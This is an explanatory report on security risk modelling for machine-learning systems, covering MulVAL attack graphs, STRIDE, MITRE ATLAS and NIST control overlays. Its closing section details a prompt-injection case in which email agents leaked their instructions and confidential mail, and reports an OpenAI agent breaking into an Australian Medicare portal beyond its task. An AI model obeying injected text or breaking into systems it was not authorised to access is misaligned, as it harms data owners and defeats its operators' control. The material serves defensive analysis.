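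Product reviewers can't attack this model physically, so the old success rate must have been at least 60% for the score to reach 5.984, even with feasibility and impact at their maximum. The correct new score therefore lies between 1.8 and 3.0. At the top of that range, evasion would still be the system's most serious threat, and the owner would have turned their attention to the slowdown attacks too early. The malware company can avoid this mistake by recording feasibility, success rate and impact separately for each attack, then replacing only the number that a defence changes.

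## Attack graphs that join network breaches to attacks on models

A severity score rates one technique at a time, but a real attack may take several steps. Someone who wants to poison the malware company's classifier might break into its public website, then use the web server to reach the feature store. An *attack graph* maps the steps an attacker could take through a particular network and the conditions each step requires. The graph leaves out attacks whose conditions the network doesn't meet.

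Bitton and colleagues generate their graphs with MulVAL, the network-risk tool they had criticised for treating training data like any other file. They extended it with facts and rules for machine learning.

### Facts, rules and alternative routes

MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005, starts with facts about a network, such as the programs on each machine, their known flaws and the connections that firewalls allow. Scanners and public databases supply much of this information. MulVAL then applies *interaction rules*, which list what each attack step requires and what the attacker gains from it. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, MulVAL adds the gain to its facts, where it may satisfy the conditions of another rule. The process ends when no rule adds anything new.

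Analysts write the rules in Datalog, a language for logical deduction. A simplified rule for breaking into a machine looks like this:

`canRunCode(A, H) :- runs(H, P), remoteFlaw(H, P), canReach(A, H, P)`

The sign `:-` means "if", the commas between conditions mean "and", and the capital letters are variables. In words, attacker *A* can run code on machine *H* if *H* runs a program *P*, *P* has a remotely exploitable flaw, and *A* can reach *P* over the network. The full rule also matches the port, the numbered channel on which the program accepts connections, and gives the attacker the same privileges as the program.

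The resulting graph has three kinds of node. The analyst or a scanner enters *primitive facts*, MulVAL works out *derived facts*, and *rule nodes* connect them. A rule node is an AND node, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. A derived fact is an OR node, because any one of several rules may establish it. For example, an attacker could gain write access to the malware company's labels by breaking into a database or by bribing the labelling contractor. Breaking into the database requires both a network connection and a flaw.

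Formally, the graph is a tuple

AG = (*N*_r, *N*_p, *N*_d, *E*, *L*, *G*)

where *N*_r, *N*_p and *N*_d are the sets of rule nodes, primitive facts and derived facts, *L* labels the nodes, and *G* is the attacker's goal. The edges *E* run only from facts to rules and from rules to derived facts. An engineer who doubts a result can therefore trace it back to the facts and rules behind it. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) uses the same method for software suppliers, which are missing from the fifteen pipeline assets.

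MulVAL assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that attackers never lose what they have gained. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* that this keeps the graph manageable. If an attacker could make 30 different gains, MulVAL would need 30 nodes for them, whereas a tool that listed every combination would need about a billion.

### From machines to models

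Bitton and colleagues connect a network to a model by adding a fact that records which pipeline the model belongs to, which machine holds the model, and where its training data is. This fact represents dependence between assets, which their ontology does not. They also describe data-processing jobs and computing clusters. One rule treats raw data on a cluster's gateway machine as also present on every worker machine, so a break-in at any worker can expose it.

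Further rules turn ordinary access into the capabilities of an adversary:

- Someone who can read the model file has access to the model, and therefore knowledge of it.
- Someone can also gain knowledge of the model without a break-in if the model is public.
- Someone who can reach the prediction service over the network can query the model.

These capabilities then become conditions in the rules for attacks on models. The preprint's rule for evasion using verdicts alone (AT3) has five conditions, and its rule for targeted poisoning with a surrogate model (AT7) has ten.

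| Condition | Direct evasion | Evasion through poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person is malicious | The person is malicious |
| Target | The model exists | The model exists |
| Weakness | Crafted inputs can fool the model | Poisoned data can corrupt the model, and attacks prepared on another model work on it |
| Knowledge of the task | Any level | Full |
| Queries that return verdicts | Full access | Limited access |
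| Surrogate data | Not needed | Full access |
| Training data | Not needed | Limited write access |
| Labels | Not needed | Limited write access |
| Retraining | Not needed | The company retrains continuously |

Direct evasion requires full query access because the attacker has to find where the verdict changes, whereas an attacker who uses poisoning only needs to submit the finished malware.

The poisoning rule is too strict and too loose for the malware company. It requires write access to labels, so MulVAL would miss an outsider who plants a backdoor in harmless, correctly labelled programs. It also has no condition for data validation or A/B testing, so the path would stay in the graph even if the company introduced both. An analyst could fix the first problem by adding a rule for attacks with correct labels. For the second, the company could record whether each check is working and let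 the rule apply only when the attacker can get past the checks.

### The demonstration network

Bitton and colleagues tried the extension on a small, deliberately vulnerable network with eight components. Two of them are in a *demilitarised zone*, a part of the network that outsiders can reach but that a firewall separates from the internal machines.

| Component | Location | Role in the example |
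|---|---|---|
| Client application | Internet | Sends queries; an attacker can pose as a legitimate client |
| Firewall 1 | Edge of the internet | Lets outsiders reach the web server and prediction service |
| Web server | Demilitarised zone | Runs a version of Apache with a flaw that lets outsiders run code |
| Prediction service | Demilitarised zone | Serves a model that is open to evasion and poisoning |
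| Firewall 2 | Edge of the internal network | Lets the web server and prediction service reach the feature store |
| Feature store | Internal network | Supplies training data; has a flaw that lets outsiders alter them |
| Training server | Internal network | Deploys a newly trained model every hour |
| Model repository | Internal network | Stores models and their settings |

The feature store is vulnerable to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database request. The researchers left out A/B testing for simplicity. To keep the graph readable, they also restricted MulVAL to the threat of evasion and the two techniques in the previous table.

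MulVAL found two paths. In direct evasion, the attacker reaches the prediction service from the internet, queries it as a client and searches for a change that flips the verdict. In the breach path, the attacker:

1. reaches the web server from the internet
2. exploits the flaw in Apache to take control of it
3. connects from the web server to the feature store through firewall 2
4. uses SQL injection to alter the training data
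5. waits for the hourly retraining to deploy a poisoned model, then submits the targeted input.

The first four steps are an ordinary break-in, and the fifth turns it into an attack on the model.

The graph depends on accurate facts, and a mistyped port number can leave it empty. In the preprint's description of the network, the prediction service accepts connections on port 80, but firewall 1 allows traffic to it only on port 8080. The feature store listens on port 3036, while firewall 2 opens port 3306. These are surely typing errors, but MulVAL requires the ports to match, so an analyst who entered the numbers as printed would get a graph with neither path.

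### Likelihood times impact

To compare the paths, Bitton and colleagues calculate the risk at each node *a* as

Risk(*a*) = *I*_a · LH(*a*)

where *I*_a is the impact and LH(*a*) is the likelihood that the attacker gets there. For an ordinary flaw, the likelihood comes from the complexity rating in version 2 of CVSS, the standard severity score: 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. For an attack on a model, it comes from the performance rating in CMLVSS, the severity score for machine learning. All other primitive facts have a likelihood of 1.

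The likelihoods then combine through the graph:

LH(AND) = ∏ LH(*a*ᵢ)

LH(OR) = 1 − ∏ (1 − LH(*a*ᵢ))

The preprint gives the OR formula in a longer but equivalent form. In the demonstration, each of the three possible goals (tampering, denial of service and information disclosure) contributes about a third to the impact.

| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evasion | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
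| Breach and poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

In the breach path, the 0.71 is for the flaw in Apache, the 0.61 for SQL injection, and the 0.35 for poisoning. The researchers count poisoning as both tampering and denial of service, so it gets twice the impact of evasion. Even so, they conclude the owner should deal with direct evasion first, because the breach path requires the attacker to exploit more weaknesses.

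### Does direct evasion really come first?

The preprint's formula for attacks on models assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high performance, but its example uses 0.35 for poisoning, whose performance it rates as low. With 0.71, the breach path scores 0.203 and direct evasion scores 0.201, which reverses their ranking in the example.

The error is almost certainly in the formula, not the example. The formula uses the same numbers in the same order as the one for ordinary flaws, where low complexity makes an attack easier. Low performance should make success less likely, so someone probably copied the numbers without reversing them. Anyone who implements the method from the preprint would reproduce the error, so they should check the formula in the 2023 article by Bitton and colleagues.

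The other contradiction concerns impact. The preprint's table of attacks, its description of targeted poisoning and the conclusion of the MulVAL rule all list the technique as tampering only. The impact should then be 0.33, which halves the risk of the breach path to 0.05 and strengthens the case for direct evasion.

The next table shows whether the ranking holds under both impact values. In the third row, the public can contribute training data, as at the malware company, so the attacker can poison the data without a breach. In the last row, the attacker gets two independent attempts at every step.

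| Change to the example | Direct evasion | Poisoning, impact 0.66 | Poisoning, impact 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Low performance means 0.71 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.101 |
| Public can contribute training data | 0.201 | 0.231 | 0.116 |
| Two attempts at each step | 0.280 | 0.296 | 0.148 |

Any one of these changes puts poisoning ahead if poisoning has an impact of 0.66, but none does if the impact is 0.33, so the ranking depends mainly on how much harm poisoning causes. Counting the types of harm is a poor way to measure that. A backdoor in the malware classifier and direct evasion are both tampering, so both would get 0.33, but the backdoor might let through every file with the attacker's marker, while direct evasion may require new work for each file.

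Giving every goal the same weight also ignores the views of the experts the researchers consulted. The experts' weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.39 for tampering, 0.14 for denial of service and 0.47 for disclosure. With these weights, direct evasion scores 0.24, and the breach path scores 0.08 even if poisoning counts as both tampering and denial of service. A company whose customers would leave after an outage might reasonably choose very different weights.

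Even with a correct ranking of risks, the company must consider how feasible each fix is when deciding what to fix first. The OR formula gives a 0.67 chance that the attacker evades the model by at least one of the two paths. Patching Apache would reduce this only to 0.61, while blocking direct evasion would reduce it to 0.15. Patching Apache is a routine update, but the company can't simply block direct evasion, because the weakness has no patch and customers need to query the model.

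The demonstration considered only evasion, but the patch may also protect the training data, which the same breach would expose if the SQL flaw lets an attacker read the feature store. The risk of exposure is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.14, higher than the risk of poisoning in the original example. The company should install the patch immediately, then spend most of its effort defending against direct evasion.

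### Shared steps and repeated attempts

The likelihood formulas treat the inputs to each node as independent, but inputs often share an earlier step. The poisoning rule requires write access to both training data and labels. If one breach of the feature store provides both, the AND formula multiplies the likelihood of that breach, 0.43, by itself. This lowers the calculated risk of the breach path from 0.10 to 0.04, although the attacker needs only one breach. The worked example avoids this error by counting each flaw once.

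At an OR node, shared steps have the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker who controls the web server (0.71) can alter the training data through SQL injection (0.61) or a stolen password (0.5). The formula treats these as separate routes with likelihoods of 0.43 and 0.36, and combines them into 0.63. But both routes fail if the attacker can't take control of the web server, so the true figure is 0.71 × (1 − 0.39 × 0.5) = 0.57. Bayesian attack graphs can represent this dependence with conditional probabilities, but Tayouri and colleagues found no tool that generates these graphs.

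The probabilities are also questionable. The values 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 are coefficients from the CVSS scoring formula, not measured rates of successful attacks. They have no time period attached, although a malware author who fails once can alter the file and try again. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. If SQL injection fails because an engineer has fixed the flaw, repeating it won't help. A more useful number for direct evasion would be the share of malicious files that an attacker can get past the classifier within a fixed number of queries, such as 1,000. The company could measure this share and add it to the graph.

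Monotonicity causes a further problem when models change. In the demonstration, a new model replaces the old one every hour, so an attacker who is still searching for a harmful change may have to start again. MulVAL's rule for direct evasion doesn't account for this. MulVAL also can't represent a company removing poisoned records and retraining, because the graph would still show the poisoning as successful. The analyst has to change the facts and generate a new graph.

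### Keeping the rules correct and current

MulVAL can import newly published software flaws automatically, but someone has to write a rule for each new kind of attack. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mentioned MulVAL by February 2022, of which 38 extended it. The original rules and these extensions together supplied 257 sets of attack rules. The machine-learning extension accounts for about a fifth of those sets.

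They compared the collection with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that it covered 42 of 205 entries. They concluded that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment tool yet". The covered techniques make up 34% of the recorded uses by known groups of attackers, so the share of entries covered slightly understates the collection's practical coverage. The collection had no rules for reconnaissance or for the channels through which attackers control infected machines. ATT&CK did not cover attacks on machine learning, so the comparison does not show how complete the collection's rules for those attacks are.

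Combining extensions also requires reconciling their rules and terms. Tayouri and colleagues found duplicate rules and inconsistent terms. For example, "user" meant an account on a machine in some papers and a person in others, so a rule about a stolen account might fail to connect with a rule about its owner.

Small mistakes within one set of rules can have the same effect. The preprint's rule for gaining query access describes a query with four details, but the two evasion rules use five. MulVAL would treat these as unrelated facts, so reaching the prediction service would never satisfy the condition for evasion. The direct-evasion rule also misspells the pipeline variable in its conclusion. Datalog treats the misspelling as a new variable, which could make the conclusion apply to any pipeline. The researchers generated a graph, so their working files presumably don't contain these errors.

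*Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2025), by Singhal, who co-wrote the NIST ontology, proposes a new way to model cause and effect in these systems. According to NIST's summary of the paper, existing frameworks don't adequately handle the new causal relationships. That is true of MulVAL's original rules but less true of the extension, which links a model to its training data. *ATAG* (2025) also extends MulVAL, to applications built on AI agents.

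Language models could reduce the work of writing rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used them to turn reports of real attacks into Datalog-style rules. The models first list the attacker's actions, then work out what each action requires and achieves, translate these conditions into a fixed vocabulary and repair broken links. The rules led to the chosen goal for 19 of the 20 reports. The conditions had an average F1 score of 80.9%, which counts both errors and omissions.

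In a test on four of the reports, the full staged process scored 94.5%, while asking GPT-5.2 to produce all the rules at once scored 51.3%. The high rate of reaching the goal is weaker evidence because Hou and colleagues took the starting facts from the same reports as the rules. It shows that the steps connect, but not that they would work on a real network.

One of the successes, from a report on several Sodinokibi ransomware campaigns, was partly false because the language model gave the victims' machines in every campaign the same name. The software then joined a break-in from one campaign to a stolen password from another, producing a path that no attacker in the report had followed. A similar mistake at the malware company might merge the test database with the live one and show a breach of customers' files that couldn't happen.

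*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) builds attack graphs by combining rules drafted by language models with facts from security scanners. Stevanovic and Wachter tested the system on 54 web-hacking exercises with known solutions. For every exercise, the system produced a graph in which the attacker reached a goal, but 24 of the graphs contained none of the flaws that the solution required. On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph were unrelated to the intended solution, though some of these may have been real alternatives rather than false paths.

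The median exercise took 24.9 seconds, including 2.7 seconds of reasoning in MulVAL, so speed was not the obstacle. Both teams used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better rules. The malware company would still have to check generated rules against cases where it knows the answer, because a graph that reaches its goal by the wrong route looks like a success. It could describe a network with one known path, remove each fact the path needs, one at a time, and confirm that the path disappears each time.

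## Countermeasures in STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's control overlays

An attack graph can show that poisoning through the feature store is one of the malware company's most serious risks, but not which control would reduce that risk at the lowest cost. The adapted ontology doesn't help, because it omits the 2010 scheme's entity for security mechanisms. Three other approaches lead to controls more directly. STRIDE starts from a diagram of the system, MITRE ATLAS from attackers' techniques, and NIST's control overlays from a catalogue of controls.

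### Six questions about a feature store

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst diagrams the system's outside parties, processes, data stores and data flows, then considers all six threats for each one. The table shows this step for the malware company's feature store, assuming that the store keeps each file's label beside its features.

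| Question | Example at the feature store | Nearest of the eight threats | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: can someone pose as a trusted user or program? | An intruder writes records with a stolen key | None | A separate, expiring key for each job |
| Tampering: can someone alter data? | An intruder inflates the count of customers' machines that held a file | Model corruption, evasion | Signed records |
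| Repudiation: can someone deny what they did? | An analyst changes a label and leaves no trace | None | A log that analysts can't edit |
| Information disclosure: can someone read secrets? | An intruder copies the features | Data reconstruction | Encryption, limits on reading |
| Denial of service: can someone stop the service? | A flood of requests leaves the classifier without features | Model denial of service | A backup store |
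| Elevation of privilege: can someone gain extra rights? | A read-only account gains the right to write | None | Regular reviews of each account's rights |

Spoofing and elevation of privilege are missing from Bitton and colleagues' eight threats, but an attack graph can include both as steps in a break-in. The adapted ontology doesn't include repudiation at all, because a missing record doesn't itself violate integrity, availability or confidentiality. But a missing record can make poisoning much harder to undo. Suppose 40 analysts have each labelled 2,500 files, and the company learns that one of them took bribes. If a log shows who set each label, the company has to recheck 2,500 files instead of all 100,000.

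STRIDE also has a gap, since none of its questions naturally leads an analyst to consider evasion. For example, a malware author who edits their own program to avoid detection isn't impersonating anyone or altering anything that belongs to the company.

### STRIDE for a pedestrian detector

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to a system that finds pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars. The paper's diagram of the system has 16 elements, which gives 96 combinations of element and threat. The paper rates six combinations as highly likely, and five of those concern the images that enter the system from outside.

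They then set six security goals that roughly mirror the six threats. For instance, authentication counters spoofing and accountability counters repudiation. The ten controls that serve these goals include encryption, access limits, checks on incoming data and audit logs.

The experiments covered only defences that change how the model learns. Zhang and colleagues combined four of them: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training before the model overfits, training on adversarial images, and having one model learn from another. They tested the combination against three attacks. One poisoned the training data by moving some pedestrian labels onto objects such as trees. The other two altered images at inference, one with the fast gradient sign method and the other with DeepFool, which repeatedly nudges an image towards the nearest point where the model's output changes.

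The table shows the average share of reasonably visible pedestrians that the detector missed.

| Attack | No defence | Four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, with a 10% chance of moving each label | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and fast gradient sign method | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

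The defences add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate when nobody attacks, and remove 20.7 points when someone uses the fast gradient sign method. If an attacker crafts a share *p* of all the images, the defences reduce the total number of misses only when

20.7*p* > 1.5(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to exceed about 7%, and few cars are likely to encounter that many crafted images. An operator might still want the defences, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, but cars using them would miss more pedestrians on ordinary days. The case for the defences is much stronger if poisoning is likely, because a poisoned model also makes mistakes on ordinary images.

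Stronger protection raises the miss rate and slows both training and detection. In a separate comparison, the undefended detector settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the training data. With the strongest training against crafted images, it took 450 passes and settled at 23.65%. The defended detector also needed 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39, but this matters less because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about 11 centimetres in the extra time.

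These results are weak evidence for STRIDE itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their analysis with one made without STRIDE, and most specialists would have thought of poisoning and crafted images anyway. They also didn't measure how much the access limits or audit logs helped, or test an attack designed to bypass the four defences.

### STRIDE-AI and its chatbot

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, redefined the six categories for AI:

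- Spoofing becomes a fake service that poses as a trusted model to collect users' prompts.
- Tampering becomes poisoning.
- Repudiation becomes *provenance loss*, when nobody can trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through queries.
- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes *alignment bypass*, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

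The new examples are useful, but they narrow the questions. An analyst who took them literally would look for fake models and might overlook a stolen key to the feature store. Evasion still has no category, although the framework recommends software for testing it.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz evaluated the framework on one chatbot in a test environment. The chatbot used the language model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified hidden instructions in those emails as a likely threat, then ran 50 hostile prompts of five kinds, three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The rate fell to 15% after the researchers stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to separate it from the chatbot's instructions. Their risk score, which multiplies likelihood by impact on scales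 from 1 to 5, fell from 20 to 10.

The improvement is hard to attribute to those two measures. Direct requests to break the rules need no retrieved document, yet their success rate fell from 70% to 10%. The percentages also seem to be rounded, since 30 trials of one kind of prompt can't produce the reported rates of 75% or 85%. The test measured the repairs rather than the six categories. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that a single case is a narrow basis and that different analysts might give different risk scores.

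### MITRE ATLAS

A team that works only from its own diagram may worry about attacks that nobody uses and overlook common ones. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, has a similar catalogue for AI called ATLAS. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes its main parts. *Tactics* are attackers' goals at each stage of an attack, and *techniques* are the methods they use to achieve them. *Mitigations* counter particular techniques, and *case studies* match documented attacks to the techniques involved.

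MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. Version 5.1.0, released two months later, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. Version 5.4.0 added more in February 2026, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports another update in April and a move to monthly releases. By comparison, Bitton and colleagues' catalogue has 21 techniques and no schedule for adding more.

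Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also recorded the *maturity* of each technique, meaning the strength of the evidence that it works or that attackers use it. For example, "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research. The malware company could use this rating to prioritize attacks with stronger evidence. But the rating may be too low for evasion, since malware that evades detection can go unnoticed.

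If ATLAS links a mitigation to a technique, the company knows the control is relevant, but not how well it would work or what it would cost. It could find out by imitating the attack before and after installing the control. Cunningham and Dotter describe early work on playbooks for such exercises, starting with attacks on companies' chatbots.

### NIST's control overlays

Many organisations already choose their security measures, or controls, from NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue. A *control overlay* adapts that catalogue to one type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

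The outline that NIST (2026) published in January covers predictive AI, the category that includes malware classifiers. Its two examples are a system that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applications. NIST plans to develop each overlay in three steps:

1. Match the attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have. NIST assumes a system with a moderate FIPS 199 rating and the standard set of controls for that rating.
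3. Adapt the controls to the examples.

The outline gives guidance for 11 sample controls, six of which, including threat modelling, are outside the standard set. NIST names 48 other candidates, ranging from event logging and differential privacy to automatic voltage controls for power equipment.

Each sample control lists the attacks it addresses, a connection the adapted ontology lacks. The guidance on *least privilege*, for example, is to give training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring software separate identities, and to limit each service account to particular data and models. The malware company's training job could then read the feature store but not write to it, so someone who stole the job's key couldn't use it to poison the data.

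NIST does not estimate how much each control costs or how much it reduces an attack's chance of success. NIST also assumes in the overlay that ordinary security already works. A company that forgets to revoke an exposed key, as LiteLLM did, should fix that before it adds controls for machine learning.

NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 but left earlier documents unaltered. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name doesn't limit the project to more advanced systems, and predictive models are still one of its five use cases.

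NIST had planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to complete all five in 2027. When NIST updated the project's page in October, the latest overlay document there was still the January outline. The attack numbers in that outline may also change, because NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack taxonomy on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December.

### Why controls don't add up

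Suppose a filter on incoming files and retraining on crafted files would each stop 600 of 1,000 crafted files. If the two work independently, only 160 files get past both (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they stop the same 600, 400 get through and the second control stops no additional files. FRAME's recalculation after retraining doesn't reveal such overlaps, because it covers one defence at a time.

A defence against one attack can also weaken protection against another. The malware company might *watermark* its classifier by training it to give an unusual answer to certain secret files, so that the company can recognise a stolen copy. Earlier research found that training on crafted inputs, which makes a classifier harder to fool, usually suppresses such watermarks. Using this defence would therefore make it harder for the company to prove that a rival had copied its classifier.

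Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built software to test such combinations. They started with 35 published defences and excluded 11 that had no public code, four that handled tables of data rather than images, and six with faults they couldn't repair. They included 11 of the remaining 14 and ran more than 700 combinations on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs.

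They compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier research, and counted a pair as conflicting if at least one metric, such as accuracy on crafted images or detection of the watermark, fell by more than 2%. Eight pairs conflicted, including all six that contained a defence against crafted inputs. Evasion is one of the malware company's main threats, and a defence against it may well interfere with the company's other controls.

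Other combinations suggest that the stage at which a defence acts can matter. In the table below, *fingerprinting* means recognising a copied model by its natural behaviour, without a planted watermark.

| Aims of the two defences | Conflicting version | Compatible version |
|---|---|---|
| Resist crafted inputs and poisoning | Train on crafted inputs, then clean the finished model | Remove outliers from the data, then train on crafted inputs |
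| Resist crafted inputs and fingerprint the model | Add resistance during training | Add resistance after training |
| Watermark the model and resist poisoning | Watermark it, then clean the finished model | Filter outliers and add the watermark before training |

In the first compatible version, both measures improved by more than 5%. But each row compares different programs as well as different stages, so the stage may not be the only cause.

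The order of two defences can matter. Removing outliers before adding the watermark gave better results than the reverse order, but only when a third defence acted later. The filter deleting watermarked images when it runs second doesn't seem to explain this, because the order should then have mattered without the third defence too.

Such effects are hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues report that another team, using its method for predicting conflicts, expected training on crafted inputs to be compatible with removing backdoors from the finished model. That team's own experiment then found a conflict between the two.

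Defences that act before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of the combinations Sharma and colleagues tested. They count improvements as interference too, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. They also kept each defence's original training settings, so some conflicts may come from incompatible settings rather than aims. They tested only one small classifier on one collection of photographs, so the malware company can't use the results to predict which pairs would conflict in its own system.

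Zhang and colleagues' four defences generally worked well together on the pedestrian detector, though it sometimes missed fewer pedestrians with only early stopping and training on crafted images. Because their main measure was missed pedestrians, they wouldn't have noticed if the defences had made the training data easier to extract.

The malware company could restore the missing entity by recording, for each control, which attacks it reduces and by how much, how it affects accuracy and computing time, and at what stage of the pipeline it acts. A `weakens` link between two controls would record a known conflict. Before deploying a new control, the company should repeat its tests with all the other controls switched on, covering every attack it cares about, including those the new control isn't meant to stop.

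## Language models, agents and harm without an attacker

Every attack on the malware company so far has come from a person who meant harm, and the victims have been the company or its customers. Neither is a safe assumption with language models, or with the *agents* that use them to carry out tasks with software tools. A stranger's email can redirect an agent, a paying customer can use a model against a third party, and an agent can break into a system without anyone wanting it to. Harm can also come from events that involve no attacker, such as a power cut.

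### Text that acts as a command

Suppose the malware company adds an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' messages, searches the support mailbox and sends replies. At each step, the software joins the company's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into text that the model will read. Database programmers can prevent a similar problem, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally reliable safeguard.

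*ATAG* (June 2025) describes an attack of this kind on an automatic email responder. One agent hands out the work, and four others fetch, categorise and prioritise the emails and draft replies. All five used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The attacker could only send emails and read any replies:

1. The attacker sent test emails, noticed that only some got a reply, and guessed that something was filtering them.
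2. The next email threatened the agents with termination and asked for their instructions and settings. The categorising agent added these to its output. The drafting agent, which had orders not to alter the content, emailed them to the attacker.
3. A final email, marked as urgent, asked for a search of the past week's messages with subjects such as "Confidential". The drafting agent ran the search and replied with each message's subject, sender and first 50 characters.

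Access capability is the entity that fails here. The attacker had no read access to the mailbox, so an analyst would have recorded only that the attacker could submit text and see the answer. But the drafting agent had permission to search the mailbox and send mail, and the attacker used both permissions through the agent. The asset list is also misleading, because it would class an email as data even when the email works as a command.

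A new relation would repair most of this. In the notation of attack-graph rules, it could be

`canUse(A, P) :- canWrite(A, D), reads(M, D), obeysTextIn(M, D), hasPermission(M, P)`

In words, attacker *A* can use permission *P* if *A* can write a document *D* that model *M* reads, and *M* obeys instructions in *D* and holds *P*. The rule also suggests a control, which is to split the assistant in two so that the half that reads strangers' emails can't search the mailbox and passes only a case number to the half that can.

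### Customers who harm somebody else

Suppose the assistant also explains how malware works, and a paying customer uses its answers to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. The customer used only the access they had paid for. Nobody altered the company's data, read its secrets or interrupted its service. The same is true when someone uses a language model to scam people, a more ordinary misuse that *ATAG* mentions.

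The adversary and the access are easy to record, but the impact isn't. Bitton and colleagues define impact as an effect on the vulnerable assets, and the hospital isn't one of the company's assets. They add that a security impact may lead to an "operational impact", but that is still an impact on the owner. The misuse goal in NIST's attack taxonomy helps only when the customer gets round a restriction, and a customer who asks a series of innocent-looking questions may never encounter one.

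NIST counts harm more broadly in other publications. Its AI Risk Management Framework groups harms under people, organisations and ecosystems, and includes harm to communities and society under people. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) lists injury, loss of life and identity theft among its examples of impact. In the same guide, NIST also tells analysts to look for threats directed through one organisation against another, which describes the hospital case well.

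If the adapted ontology recorded the victim of each impact, the company's priorities could change. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the assistant contributes to an attack that costs a hospital $10 million and the company $200,000 in lost business. The expected yearly loss is $10,000 if the company counts only its own loss, and $510,000 if it also counts the hospital's. A filter that costs $50,000 a year and halves that chance would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $5,000 a year, so it would look like a waste of money, but it would reduce the combined expected loss by $255,000.

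Adding the new entry doesn't guarantee that the company will care about the larger number, which is hard to estimate because the company doesn't know who the victims will be. The sum also leaves out the drawbacks of a filter, which could block a hospital's own security staff because they might ask the assistant exactly the same questions as the ransomware author.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

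An agent may itself do damage, using access that its operator gave it or that it found. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

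There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, created a small test file and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records or personal information.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the company as saying its models "took actions we did not intend". The article dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it a month earlier. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

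*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

For the portal's owner, most of the adapted ontology works well. The portal is the asset, the server's flaw is the vulnerability, and the threat is disclosure. The adversary is harder to identify. Bitton and colleagues define it as an individual, group or state responsible for an incident. This definition doesn't mention malice, so an analyst could name OpenAI as the responsible group. But a profile of OpenAI would describe the wrong party, because the company had not asked for a break-in and the agent's abilities determined what happened. The attack-graph rules for evasion and poisoning also require a malicious person. A simple repair would be to let adversaries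 include software and to make malice optional.

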